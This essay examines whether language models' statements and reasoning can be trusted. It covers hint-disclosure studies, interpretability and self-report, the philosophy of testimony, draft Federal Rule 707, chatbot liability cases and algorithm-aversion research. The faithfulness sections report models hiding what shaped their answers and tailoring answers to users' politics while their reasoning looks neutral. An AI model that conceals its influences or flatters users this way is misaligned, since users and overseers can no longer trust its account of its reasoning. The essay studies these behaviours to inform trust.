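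Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in those tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not disclose hints noticeably more often than smaller ones.

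The higher figures don't show that models became more honest in a year. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but Young used more blatant hints and a broader definition of disclosure, and the provider may have updated the model. The overall rate in Young's study also rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when a different automatic method graded the same 10,276 cases. These percentages are more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often you can believe a model's reasoning.

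Disclosure also varied widely with the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 53.9% of those attributed to a professor and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice. Reading the reasoning text is therefore a relatively unreliable way to find out whether a model is merely deferring to an authority.

### What the user gets to see

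Young's figures describe the reasoning text, but many people read only the answer. In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), he searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning text and answer | 32.4% |
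| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with the words appearing in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Searching for words is a crude method, because a text can mention the professor without disclosing that the professor changed the answer. That probably explains why the professor hint seems to be disclosed so often in this analysis and so rarely in Young's other one. But it doesn't easily explain the gap between reasoning text and answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of the available evidence.

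Users of commercial products often can't see a model's full reasoning text. According to *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), OpenAI provides a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning and keeps the rest private. Asking the model directly may not help. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers gave several models 100 prompts meant to draw out their reasoning. GPT-5 answered the questions but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of them, which none of the other models did. A summary may show roughly what a model considered, but it may also leave out an important sentence.

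### Influences nobody planted as a hint

Users rarely tell a chatbot that they have stolen the answer key, but they do let it read their email. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models disclose that they have adapted an answer to the user's views. One prompt concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received text indicating that the user was liberal or conservative. The same text came either in the user's message or from a software tool, as if the model had looked up the user's notes. It either stated the user's politics outright or consisted of raw emails from which the model had to infer them.

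The researchers took the answers that sided with the user and counted how often the reasoning text mentioned a decision to adapt to the user's preference. On all 15 models, it did so less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The first gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models, and telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. Some answers may have agreed with the user by coincidence, leaving nothing to disclose, so the exact rates are uncertain. But a chatbot with access to your inbox could apparently end up giving answers that match your politics while its reasoning reads like a neutral weighing of the issues.

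Reasoning can also be unfaithful when the prompt contains nothing to influence it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work in which leading models contradicted themselves on matched questions, for instance by answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A person who reads only one of the answers may find its reasoning sensible.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model that has to keep track of many intermediate results can use the text as a person uses scrap paper, and the text then helps produce the answer. Following a hint requires no such working, so hint tests may make reasoning text look less faithful than it is on long, difficult problems. On easy problems, the text may look more faithful than it is, since the same paper cites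 evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers in a field called interpretability can sometimes study a model's internal computations instead of relying on its text. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes. One estimated the approximate total, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 must add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens.

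People can usually describe correctly how they added two numbers in their head, so the comparison favours them here. Their advantage is smaller for simpler mental acts. Nisbett and Wilson borrow another psychologist's example of asking someone for their mother's maiden name and then asking how they came up with it. The person can only reply that it just came to them. They at least know that they have no method to report, unlike the people who explained why they preferred one of four identical pairs of stockings.

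The schoolbook explanation is false as a description of what the model did, but it is a good argument that 36 plus 59 is 95. If you can follow the argument, you don't need to know how the model got the answer. An explanation's faithfulness to what the model did matters when you can't check the argument yourself and suspect that something else produced the answer. For example, if a model gives six plausible reasons for recommending a pension fund, you would want to know whether it recommended the fund because of an advertisement on the page it read.

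### Can models report on themselves?

Despite the arithmetic example, some experiments have found that models' statements about themselves are not always guesswork. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each person had randomly chosen preferences about five features, so Macbeth might dislike high ceilings. The training examples showed only the choices, not the preferences. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they would weigh each feature.

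The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions that had not learned the preferences scored close to zero, so common sense about what people like in a flat doesn't explain the correlations. When the researchers trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

Morris helped to run both this experiment and the one on people choosing homes, and the designs are similar enough to compare roughly. The human correlations, at 0.80 and above, are much higher than the models', partly because around half of the people in those studies had considered only one feature, which is easy to report. Without those people, and with the remaining answers pooled as Plunkett and colleagues pooled theirs, the standardised slope relating reported to actual weights was 0.44 and 0.58 in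 the two studies of homes and 0.43 in the study of films. This measure is close to a correlation, so people who weighed several features were about as accurate as the two models. The tasks still differed a good deal, since the people were describing their own tastes across nine features and the models were describing five preferences that had just been trained into them.

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported a more direct test. He inserted patterns of internal activity representing particular concepts into running models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Luck can't explain that rate when the concept could be almost anything, but it is still far too low to rely on.

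In *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), the philosopher Kristina Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it describes only if it is really about the model that produced it and depends on the state it describes. The small models she studied did not meet these conditions. One, asked to write its own diary, described an ordinary human day. She also found that the standard denial of being conscious was almost absent from the general training text but common in the example dialogues that developers had chosen. When a model repeats this denial, it is evidence of what was in those dialogues, and the same would be true if the model had learned to claim consciousness.

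Her models were tiny by current standards, but the same conditions apply to other people's experiments. Plunkett's models meet them at least partly, because different preferences led to different reports. Claude's account of its arithmetic doesn't seem to, since the model would probably have described carrying the one however it had done the sum. Training may also change which reports meet the conditions. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that teaches models to disclose more of what influenced their answers. Many current explanations don't show the model's reasoning, but that can change.

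### What you can do to a model but not to a person

If you ask a model which of two job offers to take and it picks the first, you can open a new conversation and list the offers in the opposite order. If it now picks the other job, you have found a position effect like the one in the stocking experiment, which required 52 shoppers. You can't run this test on a friend, because she remembers what she told you a minute ago and will try to be consistent.

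You can also change one detail at a time, such as removing the salary or the remark that your father likes the first company, and see whether the advice changes. This is like the hint test without its last step, so you don't need to see any reasoning text. Or you can ask the model to argue for the job it rejected. If the new case is just as persuasive, the eloquence of the original was not a good reason to accept it. A human adviser may do this too, but repeated requests are likely to annoy them.

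Chance makes these tests less clear than they sound. Suppose a model recommends the first job in 80% of conversations, whatever the order. Two conversations will then disagree with probability

$$2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

A single changed answer shows very little, so you need to try each version several times. Any memory feature should also be off, because it may carry earlier conversations into the new one. These tests show what an answer depends on, but not whether it is true.

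The main limitation is that you can test only the influences you think of. If an answer depends on something in the training data, or on instructions from the company that set up the chatbot, rewording your question may never reveal it. Developers can do much more than users. They can read the complete reasoning text, cut it short or insert a mistake to see whether the answer changes, trace the internal computations as Anthropic did with addition, and retrain the model. Outside researchers can do most of this with downloadable models, but not with the leading commercial ones.

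Nearly everyone else learns about these inspections from published reports. If a developer announces that it has examined a model and found its reasoning sound, you have to take the word of the company selling the model. The experiments that Young and Gema's team ran are valuable partly because anyone with enough computing power can repeat them.

### Trusting what you can't inspect

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) uses a distinction that the philosopher Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig, between informants, whom we question and hold to standards, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers, which we check only for accuracy. Petruzella thinks most people treat chatbots as informants, since they argue with them and accept their corrections. But you could also treat a chatbot as a mere source, checking how often it is right without asking for its reasons.

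Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people can be entitled to believe a computer's result without first proving that the computer is reliable. In his view, an intelligible message is normally a sign of a rational source, which may include the people who built the machine. This is close to Reid's trust in human speakers. Language models are a hard case for Burge's view because they are trained directly to produce intelligible text, and would do so whether or not a particular claim had a rational source.

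Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's "computational reliabilism" (2018) avoids this problem by relying on evidence about performance. They were writing about computer simulations, which can involve too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue that scientists may still believe a simulation's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the program against known results, checks that small changes in the assumptions don't overturn the conclusions, a history of successful use, and expert judgement.

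Language models do well on some of these and badly on others. They have benchmark scores and, for some kinds of task, a long history of use. But small changes to a puzzle can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as the Google researchers found with their families of near-identical questions. Experts can also judge a weather simulation by its equations, which somebody wrote down and can defend, whereas nobody wrote down what a language model has learned about medieval history. Heersmink and colleagues warn that when a chatbot works smoothly, users stop noticing it as a tool and may come to trust it because it is easy to use rather than because they have evidence that it is reliable.

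An uninspected source doesn't always deserve less trust. If a model and a doctor are equally accurate on a large and fair sample of questions like yours, the doctor's first answer is no more likely to be true just because you can ask for her reasons. Asking may help you catch her mistakes, which is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the inspection argument implies.

Inspecting a model's reasoning matters more when its track record doesn't cover your case. This happens when you ask a new kind of question, where past success may not carry over, or when the developer replaces the model, since the record is for the old version.

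It matters, too, when a rare mistake would be disastrous. If a model has answered $n$ independent test questions without an error, the highest error rate $p$ that you can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model can answer fifty questions in a row correctly and still have an error rate of nearly 6%. To show that it makes a dangerous mistake less than once in a thousand answers, you would need about 3,000 test questions and no mistakes. Few people have that many questions, and a hospital can't collect them by waiting for patients to be harmed. But if someone can see that a model chose a dose by copying a number from the wrong column, they need only one case to identify what is wrong.

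The paper that mentions GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries also shows how reading a model's reasoning can reveal a problem that correct answers hide. The researchers gave models long sets of facts and rules and asked whether a conclusion followed. In 91 cases where a fact was missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered that the conclusion did not follow, but its reasoning identified the missing fact in only 11% of them. For 97 of 100 conclusions that did follow, it wrongly claimed that something was missing. Someone who looked only at the 91 correct answers would have thought the model was good at spotting gaps in an argument, but it seems mostly to have answered no whether or not there was a gap.

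## Does it matter that no one stands behind a model's statement?

You can hold a person responsible for what they tell you, even when you can't follow their reasoning. A doctor who gives careless advice may lose patients or her licence, and a careless friend at least owes you an apology. A language model can't lose a licence or owe anyone anything. Some philosophers think this lack of accountability makes its statements less worthy of belief. It might instead leave you just as well informed, but worse off when a statement turns out to be false.

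### Taking responsibility for a claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's statements, taken by themselves, give us "no reason for belief or action". Their argument has three steps:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it.
2. Machines can't be responsible for anything.
3. Machines therefore can't assert anything, and their output can justify a belief only if people answer for it.

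According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, you understand a claim only if you know what follows from it and what it rules out. If you tell people that an object is made entirely of copper, you commit yourself to saying that it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium, and they may ask you to defend the claim. Some of these commitments are practical. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't really mean it, because they aren't about to grab a favourite toy and run.

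For the second step, Sparrow and Flenady argue that only something capable of remorse can be responsible, and that we recognise remorse in faces and voices, so nobody could tell whether a machine that looks like a filing cabinet felt sorry. They admit that this is controversial, but their argument depends only on the conclusion that machines can't be responsible, which most writers on the ethics of AI accept for one reason or another.

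Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to another of Brandom's examples, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is a kind of measuring instrument, and it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they can't also be green. Sparrow and Flenady concede that ChatGPT can sometimes state such connections, but reply that it can't stop when a traffic light turns red, or take the blame for failing to. Driverless taxis do stop at red lights, so only the point about blame applies to machines in general.

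The parrot is also a problem for their conclusion. Brandom accepts that if the bird is reliable, you can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, just as you could from a light sensor. The squawk is then a reason for belief, even if it isn't testimony. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow a person with a record of sound judgement to vouch for a machine after watching it perform well, even if that person can't explain how it works. But the person can only vouch responsibly if the machine's output was already good evidence. Somebody who has found a chatbot reliable on 200 questions like her own can therefore believe its next answer without anyone else vouching for it.

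Sparrow and Flenady's argument works better as an account of who must answer for a mistake. If an engineer certifies a machine and it fails, "the machine said so" may excuse her, but it doesn't justify what she certified. They also worry about the opposite injustice, in which we blame people for output they never endorsed and could not check. They think we usually overlook these problems because someone, such as a manufacturer or regulator, has vouched for most machines before we use them.

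### Reputation and the source of a rumour

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* offers more practical reasons to care who is speaking. People who assert things in public stake some of their reputation on them, and others remember who was right about mathematics and who was right about handling emotions. You can also ask people what they meant, what they considered and rejected, and what they are still unsure about. If they are wrong, they can't fairly say that they were only posting something a model wrote.

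The essay also describes tracing a claim to its origin. David thinks that his group should shun Alice, because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. But Carol and Bob both got this from Eve. Suppose David began by thinking it 10% likely that Alice was dishonest, and that each report is nine times likelier if she is dishonest than if she isn't. Two independent reports would raise the probability to 90%, because

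$$\frac{1}{9} \times 9 \times 9 = \frac{9}{1}$$

If Carol and Bob are just repeating Eve, there is only one report, and the probability is 50%. David can find this out by asking them how they know. When a model writes something it learned in training, nobody can tell whether the claim came from a thousand separate witnesses or a thousand copies of one blog post. The missing speaker does affect how much you should believe in this case, because you can't trace where the claim came from. But tracing a claim doesn't require a responsible speaker. Readers can trace the claims in an anonymous leaflet with good footnotes, but not those of a famous commentator who never names a source.

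TsviBT concludes from this that writers shouldn't post a model's text if it contains a surprising claim they haven't investigated, because they don't know that the claim is correct. TsviBT adds that writers who have investigated it could write something better themselves.

Commenters objected to several parts of TsviBT's essay. One disputed its claim that no mind behind the text carries out investigations, saying that GPT-5 had visibly run code and corrected itself while working on a science problem. TsviBT answered that "investigation" here meant the kind that produces new and interesting concepts. Another commenter thought this unfairly narrowed an ordinary word, but agreed that models aren't driven to investigate as people are.

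The most helpful comment compared two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, the claim that a simple arithmetical procedure always reaches 1. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. The number would be just as valuable if a model wrote it, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless, because they are evidence only if veterans gave them.

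The commenter then applied this to a real LessWrong post that Buck had drafted himself and rewritten with Claude Opus 4.1. The post included a line about having spent a lot of time online unsupervised as a teenager. That line appeared word for word in Buck's original draft, which he also published, so readers could take it as his testimony even though a model had worked on the text around it.

Someone else pointed out that passing off a model's words as your own is bad manners for reasons that have little to do with models. The same objections apply to hiring a human ghostwriter to expand your rough notes, but ghostwriters cost too much for this to be a common problem. Readers would still be wrong to take the words as yours, even though the ghostwriter has a mind and could be held responsible.

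### Learning from words

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in *Learning from Words* (2008) that we can learn from a statement even if the speaker doesn't believe it. In her best-known example, a devout creationist teaches her pupils evolution because she considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports. The pupils come to know something their teacher doesn't believe. Lackey concluded that whether we can learn from a statement depends on its reliability rather than on what the speaker thinks.

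This seems to let machine output count as testimony, but Lackey limited testimony to persons, who have intentions, desires and goals, as Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. Someone is also accountable in her example, since the school can dismiss a teacher who gets her lessons wrong. A diary published after its author's death, such as Sylvia Plath's, is closer to a model's output. The diarist may never have meant anyone to read it and can't answer questions about it, but readers still learn from it.

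Freiman notes that most philosophers deny that a machine can testify, because it has no intentions, because we can't judge it as rational or responsible, and because it can't be an object of trust. Yet when his car's navigation system announces that a road is closed, he believes it. He proposes to call some of this "AI-testimony", which requires three things of the output:

- It states a proposition, or the listener can infer one from it.
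- An AI generated it, and no person was directly involved in delivering it.
- The listener experiences it much as they would experience a person telling them the same thing.

For the listener to gain knowledge this way, the proposition must also be true. A recorded announcement at a railway station doesn't count as AI-testimony, and neither does a text message from your brother that your phone reads aloud, because a person composed the words. Freiman leaves responsibility with the people and institutions behind the machine, and admits he hasn't worked out how to divide it among them.

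Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, objects that a new name like "AI-testimony" doesn't help anyone decide what to believe, and can even make it harder. Suppose a student asks several models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor can tell she didn't write it, but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony by Freiman's definition, even though a theory should cover cases like this.

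Bell instead proposes treating a model as if it were a human witness, without claiming that it is one, and seeing which conclusions carry over. His test comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. For a conclusion to carry over, humans and models must have similar observable features, those features must produce the relevant property in humans, and there must be no known difference that would stop them from producing it in models. Goldman's evidence for choosing between human experts, such as their past record, matters because it bears on whether an expert is likely to be right. Models have close equivalents of this evidence, so you can choose between two models in much the same way.

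Bell also lists differences, including that a model isn't sincere and doesn't suffer if it is wrong. He thinks these rarely matter in deciding whom to rely on. That is plausible when you know the model's record, but less so when you don't, since people take care partly to avoid the consequences of being wrong. Hume listed the shame of being caught in a falsehood among his grounds for believing witnesses.

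### An accurate stranger and a careless professional

Suppose you know from long experience that an anonymous tax website gives wrong answers to 2% of questions like yours, and that a named adviser, who signs everything and carries insurance, gives wrong answers to 10%. If they disagree about your tax bill and you have no other evidence, you should believe the website. The adviser's signature may well make him more careful, but his 10% error rate already reflects that.

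You might still sensibly act on the adviser's answer. If a source is wrong with probability $e$, a mistake costs you $L$, and you can recover a share $r$ of the cost, then your expected loss is

$$e \times L \times (1 - r)$$

Say a mistake costs £1,000. The website's errors cost you £20 on average, because you can't recover anything from an anonymous stranger. If the adviser's insurance would repay 90% of each loss, his errors cost you only £10 on average, even though he makes five times as many. But no payment restores a patient's health after a drug overdose, so in that case the more accurate source is the better choice.

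Accountability therefore doesn't change the probability that a claim is true if you already know the source's record. But people rarely know it. If all you know about two strangers is that one will lose money or standing if she is wrong, you have some reason to expect her to be more accurate. That reason is weak if nobody is likely to notice the mistake, and she may be no more accurate than the other stranger. The newspapers in Maier's study had editors, reputations and named reporters, but people quoted in their stories still found errors in most of the stories.

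Developers have some reason to make their models accurate, because they lose customers if a product becomes known for mistakes. That is a reason to improve the average answer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to take special care over yours, as a pharmacist might when she knows she'll see you again next week.

### Oaths, cross-examination and Rule 707

American courts accept evidence from both people and machines, and they apply different safeguards to each. A human witness swears to tell the truth, risks prosecution for lying, and has to answer the other side's questions. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what someone else told them as proof that it is true, because the original speaker isn't there to be questioned. Ordinary witnesses don't have to show a good track record. For expert witnesses, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires the judge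 to decide whether their methods are reliable before the jury hears their testimony.

The law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that some machine output deserves the same suspicion as a human witness, because a jury has to trust that what the machine reports is true. She described a New York murder case in which two programs analysed the same DNA evidence and disagreed about whether it implicated the defendant. An oath doesn't prevent programming errors, and a program can't take the stand. Roth therefore proposed other safeguards, such as letting the defence test the software with different inputs before trial and disclosing what the machine reported on other occasions.

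The federal courts have been trying to write a rule for AI evidence. According to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

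In 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a draft Rule 707, which would require machine-generated evidence to pass the test for expert testimony even if no expert presented it. Its *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some people saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that the problem was already arising in criminal cases. Most thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. People also disagreed about whether an expert should always have to vouch for the system.

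The committee's revised draft, from May 2026, applies only to artificial intelligence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, however, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show a low rate of error. The accompanying note tells judges to consider several things:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
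- whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it
- whether somebody could reproduce or audit the output

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but an expert could justify admitting it by showing how developers trained the system and how rarely it is wrong. Furman still calls the lack of cross-examination a concern, and the note suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

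Sparrow and Flenady would see the expert in this draft as the person who vouches for the machine. The exception is harder to fit into their theory, since it would rely mostly on good test results. It is also stricter than the treatment of ordinary human witnesses, who can testify without anyone having measured their error rate. That seems reasonable because jurors have spent their lives judging people's accounts and have much less experience with software, though they may be worse at judging witnesses than this suggests. Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judge whether someone is lying or telling the truth only 54% of the time.

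Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The committee considered hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. That objection isn't decisive, because hearsay law already admits some statements whose speakers can never be questioned, if the circumstances seem to make the statements trustworthy. One example is a dying person's account of who attacked them. Bellin thinks the same framework could separate good AI evidence from bad.

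No version of Rule 707 is in force. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee decided in May 2026 to study it further and that its parent committee took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

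### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. When he applied, the airline refused, because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

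Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to think one part of the site was less accurate than another. Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. His conversation was before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot probably wasn't a large language model, but the ruling didn't depend on how it worked.

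A later American case had the opposite outcome. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a false summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, soon found that the story was false, and never published it. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered any harm.

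In September 2025, by contrast, a court in Hamburg ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop spreading a false claim by its chatbot Grok that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. Grok had posted the claim publicly from its own account on the social network X.

In these cases, the courts considered whether people could reasonably rely on the statement, whether it was public, and whether the company had been careless. None of the decisions depended on whether a machine can assert anything. So someone can be legally responsible for a model's false statement even if nobody at the company ever thought it. But the Walters case shows that a company can reduce its liability by warning everyone that any answer may be wrong, without making its answers more accurate. The warning is useful to readers who take it seriously, but it doesn't help them work out which answers to doubt.

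### Putting your name to a model's words

Publishers and forums can't discipline a model, so they discipline the people who use it. Since 2023, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has held authors fully responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it, and barred them from listing an AI program as an author. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced penalties for authors whose papers contain unmistakable signs that they didn't check a model's output, such as invented references or leftover remarks from the model to its user. The penalty is a one-year ban, after which arXiv will accept their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them.

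Dietterich reasoned that if authors didn't check this, readers can't trust anything else in the paper. Gwern had made a similar inference about the post on solar storms. That inference is fair when the sign is a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, since the authors could have looked it up in a minute. The penalty will miss authors who delete the leftover remarks and check the references but leave the mistakes in the argument.

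In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a rule that writers may use a model as an assistant but must add significant value of their own and "vouch for everything in the result". Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output needs something close to this before anyone else may rely on it.

How much an author's name should reassure you depends on how much checking the author did. Suppose a model's draft contains 100 claims, of which 10 are false. If the author finds and removes eight of the false ones, two of the remaining 92 are wrong, or about 2%. If she only skims the draft and removes one, nine of the remaining 99 are wrong, or about 9%. She publishes under her name and is equally responsible for the text in both cases.

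LessWrong's rule had been in force for months when croissanthology published the solar storms post. Readers had someone to complain to, and their complaints improved the post, but its plasma physics was mostly wrong when it first appeared.

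## How do people actually weigh machine and human sources?

The note to the draft Rule 707 suggests warning jurors not to trust evidence merely because a machine produced it. For decades, psychologists worried instead that people trusted statistical formulas too little. Since the 1950s, they had found that simple formulas usually predicted things like students' grades better than experts did, but that people often preferred the experts.

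### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested the explanation that people give up on an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and forecast how well real students had done. A statistical formula made forecasts from the same kind of information. Some participants first saw 15 rounds of results for the formula, some for their own forecasts, some for both and some for neither. Everyone then bet on either their own forecasts or the formula's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each close forecast.

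Betting on the formula would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But participants who had seen the formula's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Its mistakes lowered their confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while their own larger mistakes barely changed their confidence in themselves. Seeing the formula's results also made participants less likely to choose it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Anyone who had expected the formula to be nearly perfect was right to lose some confidence in it, but that did not justify betting on a forecaster with a worse record.

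Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, told them that the answer might be 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some participants read that this figure was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

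$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163, and changes the guess to 153 has moved 50% of the way to the advice. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The true weight was 164 pounds, so nearly everyone would have done better to move all the way. Logg and her colleagues found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. When asked to predict the result, researchers in the field expected people to prefer the human advice.

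Both findings can be true because the participants were in different situations. Dietvorst's participants turned against the formula after watching it make mistakes, whereas Logg's never learned whether the advice was right. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants usually bet on the formula if they hadn't seen any results. Most of Dietvorst's participants also had to choose between the formula and their own judgement, which people tend to overrate. When Logg's team offered that choice, the preference for algorithms weakened. Professional forecasters also relied less on the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

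People respond to a machine's good record when they are told about it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed a set of experiments and found that people preferred a human medical provider to an artificial one only when the two had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the machine had done better, they clearly preferred it. The experiments had previously seemed to show that patients always prefer a human provider.

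Chatbot users are mostly in the same position as Logg's participants. A forecaster's mistakes become obvious when the results come in. But someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval king may never find out that the answer was wrong, so they have little chance to develop an aversion that depends on seeing errors.

### The same words under different labels

In medicine, people seem to trust advice less when they think a machine wrote it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people identical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI, or from a doctor working with one, than if they thought it came from a doctor alone. They were also less willing to follow it. Logg found the reverse, perhaps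 because people expect machines to estimate numbers well but not to understand patients.

People rate a language model's answers much more favorably when the sources aren't labeled. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 300 laypeople rate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and others from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from doctors. They gave the model's accurate answers the highest ratings, but they rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and often said they would follow them. The study didn't compare good and bad answers from doctors, so laypeople may be just as poor at spotting a doctor's mistakes.

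*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that models could give better advice about well-being than an online community, but labeling the advice's source may have made people less receptive to it. If readers discount every machine answer by the same amount, the label doesn't help them identify the bad ones.

Ratings also don't show whose advice people will act on. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maximilian Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations were much the same in all three groups. Since neither kind of adviser noticeably changed donations, the experiment doesn't show much about which one people would follow on a question where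 advice does change minds.

### Checking and following health advice

In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in May 2024 about where they had looked for health information in the past year. For each source they had used, respondents reported whether they had cross-checked the information and whether they had followed it.

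| Source | Users | Cross-checked | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
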